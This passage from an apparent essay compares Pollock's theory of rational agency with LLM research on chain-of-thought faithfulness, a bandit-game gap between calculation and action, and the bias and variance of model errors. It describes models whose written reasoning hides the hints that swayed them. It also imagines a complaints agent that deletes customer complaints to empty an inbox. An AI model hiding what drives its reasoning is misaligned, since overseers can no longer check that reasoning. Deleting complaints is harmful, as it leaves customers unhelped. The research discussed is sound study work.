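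These omissions don't show that anything overruled the reasoning. A model might normally answer B but, given a hint that favours C, write three paragraphs of chemistry that end in C. Its answer matches its reasoning, but the hint has influenced the reasoning itself, much as the restaurant owner's hopes influence how he explains a bad month. Pollock doesn't require agents to know everything that influences their thinking, and the experiments with switched jams showed that people don't. But the omission still matters for control, because if the hint never appears in the reasoning, the model can't check in a later step whether the professor is trustworthy.

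Researchers can directly test whether written reasoning controls an answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they found that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

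If a model gives the same answer however its reasoning changes, the reasoning doesn't control the answer. But when researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning, an unchanged answer could also mean that the model corrected the mistake in a later step, as a good reasoner should. We can partly separate these explanations by checking whether the text after the mistake contains a correction. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous when researchers cut the reasoning short, because the remaining steps may be enough to determine the answer.

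Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than other models, though not perfectly so. In *Lie to Me*, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but the test used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it might argue that the first of two rivers is longer, and then argue just as fluently that the second is longer when the question is reversed. Reasoning models were generally more faithful here too, but not entirely.

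### From the right calculation to the wrong button

A model can also reason correctly and then do something else. To measure how often this happens, Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to play the button game by a standard method, which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common version, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

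where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is how many of them were on this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely tried. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has paid an average of 0.5 over 15 tries and the blue one an average of 0.3 over 2 tries. Red scores 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.73 = 2.03, so the player should press blue. If there is a button it has never tried, *n* is 0 and the bonus has no upper limit, so it should press that one first.

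The model played 64 games of 50 presses and wrote out its calculations each time. It identified the right button in 87% of them. But even when its calculation was right, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choices.)

Under this definition, the greedy choice differs from the right choice only when the model has never pressed the button with the highest score. So in most of these cases, the model correctly calculated that it should try something new, then pressed a button it had tried before.

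In a person this would look like weakness of will, but the model's failure seems fairly specific. When Schmied and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the standard method, so it could choose well among buttons it had already tried.

They also trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the results of their own written reasoning. Both then played better. The smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons, and adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. At noughts and crosses, its average score against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Written reasoning was important to this success, because the smallest model, when trained without it, barely reached the level it had achieved with reasoning and no training.

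Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the largest model but trained the two smaller ones. Their main results after training show that the models played better, but not how often a model that calculated correctly then chose the matching button.

A designer could close this gap without any training by adding a few lines of ordinary code that read the model's scores and press the button with the highest one. OSCAR similarly passes its conclusions to a component that starts the action. If the calculations stayed as good as before, the agent would press the right button 87% of the time. The model would be unchanged, but Pollock's definition applies to whole agents, and the code would be part of this one. The added code only works when the reasoning ends in a definite instruction,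 and an agent that manages someone's correspondence will often produce no scores for it to read.

### Does longer reasoning make behaviour more consistent?

An agent might always follow its reasoning and still behave erratically, because its reasoning leads to different conclusions on different occasions. Hägele and colleagues studied this by giving models the same questions and tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. As with the café owner's forecasts, they divided the errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". This is largely unrelated to coherence in Broome's sense, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together.

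The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. In general, the longer the models reasoned about a question, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance.

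Part of the explanation is that models reason longer about harder questions. But Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same science question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, though their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since whatever makes the answers vary may also make the reasoning longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

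A higher share of variance also doesn't have to mean that a model has become less reliable. In this invented example, a model improves in both respects, but bias falls faster than variance:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 62% |
| Newer model, averaging four attempts | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 29% |

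The newer model is better, although a larger share of its remaining error is inconsistent. The last row shows how to reduce the inconsistent part. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. They note that averaging is impractical for actions, which an agent usually can't undo. An agent could still draft four replies to an email and compare them before sending one.

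Pollock's mathematicians are wary of long proofs, but extra reasoning doesn't undercut an agent's answer in the same way. When a model reasons for longer than usual about a given question, its answer is about as likely to be right as usual. Another attempt is more likely than usual to give a different answer, though, so the agent has more to gain from trying again and comparing the results.

These findings may not apply to newer models, because all the models named here date from 2025 or earlier and companies have since released much more capable ones. Results from models of different sizes don't settle whether the findings still apply. The larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though that second trend was noisy.

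### Are models better at belief than at action?

Pollock thought that people come closer to full rationality in belief than in action. The button game seems to show the same pattern in a language model, which usually calculated correctly but often failed to act on the result. However, the researchers had told the model exactly how to calculate the answer, which made the belief part of the task unusually easy. In the tests with hints, models answered factual questions incorrectly, which is closer to a failure of belief. The failure rates in the game and the hint tests measure different things, so we can't compare them, and the experiments on people had the same problem.

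Where models and people fail in similar ways, the causes may differ. Pollock attributes people's failures partly to likings they have acquired through conditioning, but an explanation of Gemma2's failures need not assume that it likes familiar buttons. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's habit of repeating the most frequent button comes from its early training, in which it learned to imitate text. In their game, the model also "presses" a button by writing the button's name after its reasoning, so the gap between its judgement and its action is between two parts of the same text.

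A better comparison would adapt the proposed experiment with jelly beans. Researchers could run the same model on the same game many times. In half the runs they would ask it to recommend a button to another player, and in the other half they would ask it to press one itself. Suppose it recommends the right button in 90% of runs but presses it in only 30%. The game and the information are identical, so the difference must come from what the researchers asked the model to do. This would be good evidence of a gap between judgement and action, though it wouldn't show whether the gap has the same cause as a smoker's.

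### Reasoning in the service of bad goals

An agent could pass all these tests and still do harm, because Pollock's definition requires its reasoning to be in control but doesn't require its goals to be good. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints. The agent's quick response is to answer them in order, but its goal is to empty the inbox. It reasons that deleting the complaints would be faster, so it overrides its quick response and deletes them, leaving the customers worse off.

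In Pollock's model, an agent can criticise a goal by asking how much it would like the result if it knew the facts. If the company built the agent to like situations in which customers get the help they need, the agent can discover that an empty inbox is a bad goal, because it wouldn't like the result if it knew customers were still waiting. But if the company built it to like empty inboxes, the agent has made no mistake that reasoning could reveal.

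This is also why Pollock wanted to limit an agent's power over its own beliefs. If it could believe whatever it wanted, it could believe that its goals were satisfied and do nothing to achieve them. The complaints agent could then be content without answering or deleting anything.

Hume gives reasoning less authority than Pollock does. Suppose the agent wants an empty inbox for its own sake, knows it would like that less than helping the customers, and has no desire to be in a situation it would like more. Pollock would call its desire for an empty inbox irrational. Hume would not, because the desire doesn't rest on a mistake about the facts or about how to empty the inbox. But if the agent would like the empty inbox more, neither view gives us grounds to call it irrational.

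Hitchcock calls Pollock's model of practical reasoning solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial, and these are serious faults in an agent that works for other people. A designer could make the agent's liking for its situation depend on how those people are doing. Pollock's definition permits this but doesn't require it, so the agent's concern for them would come from the designer's choice of likings, not from the supremacy of its reasoning.

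Better rational control might make bad goals more dangerous. Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of consistent error. A model may fail to pursue the objective it was trained for, or that objective may differ from what people intended. They worry that if developers specify the objective badly, the second source will account for most errors as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. For example, an erratic agent with the goal of emptying an inbox might delete complaints on some days and answer them on others, whereas an agent fully controlled by its reasoning would delete them every day.
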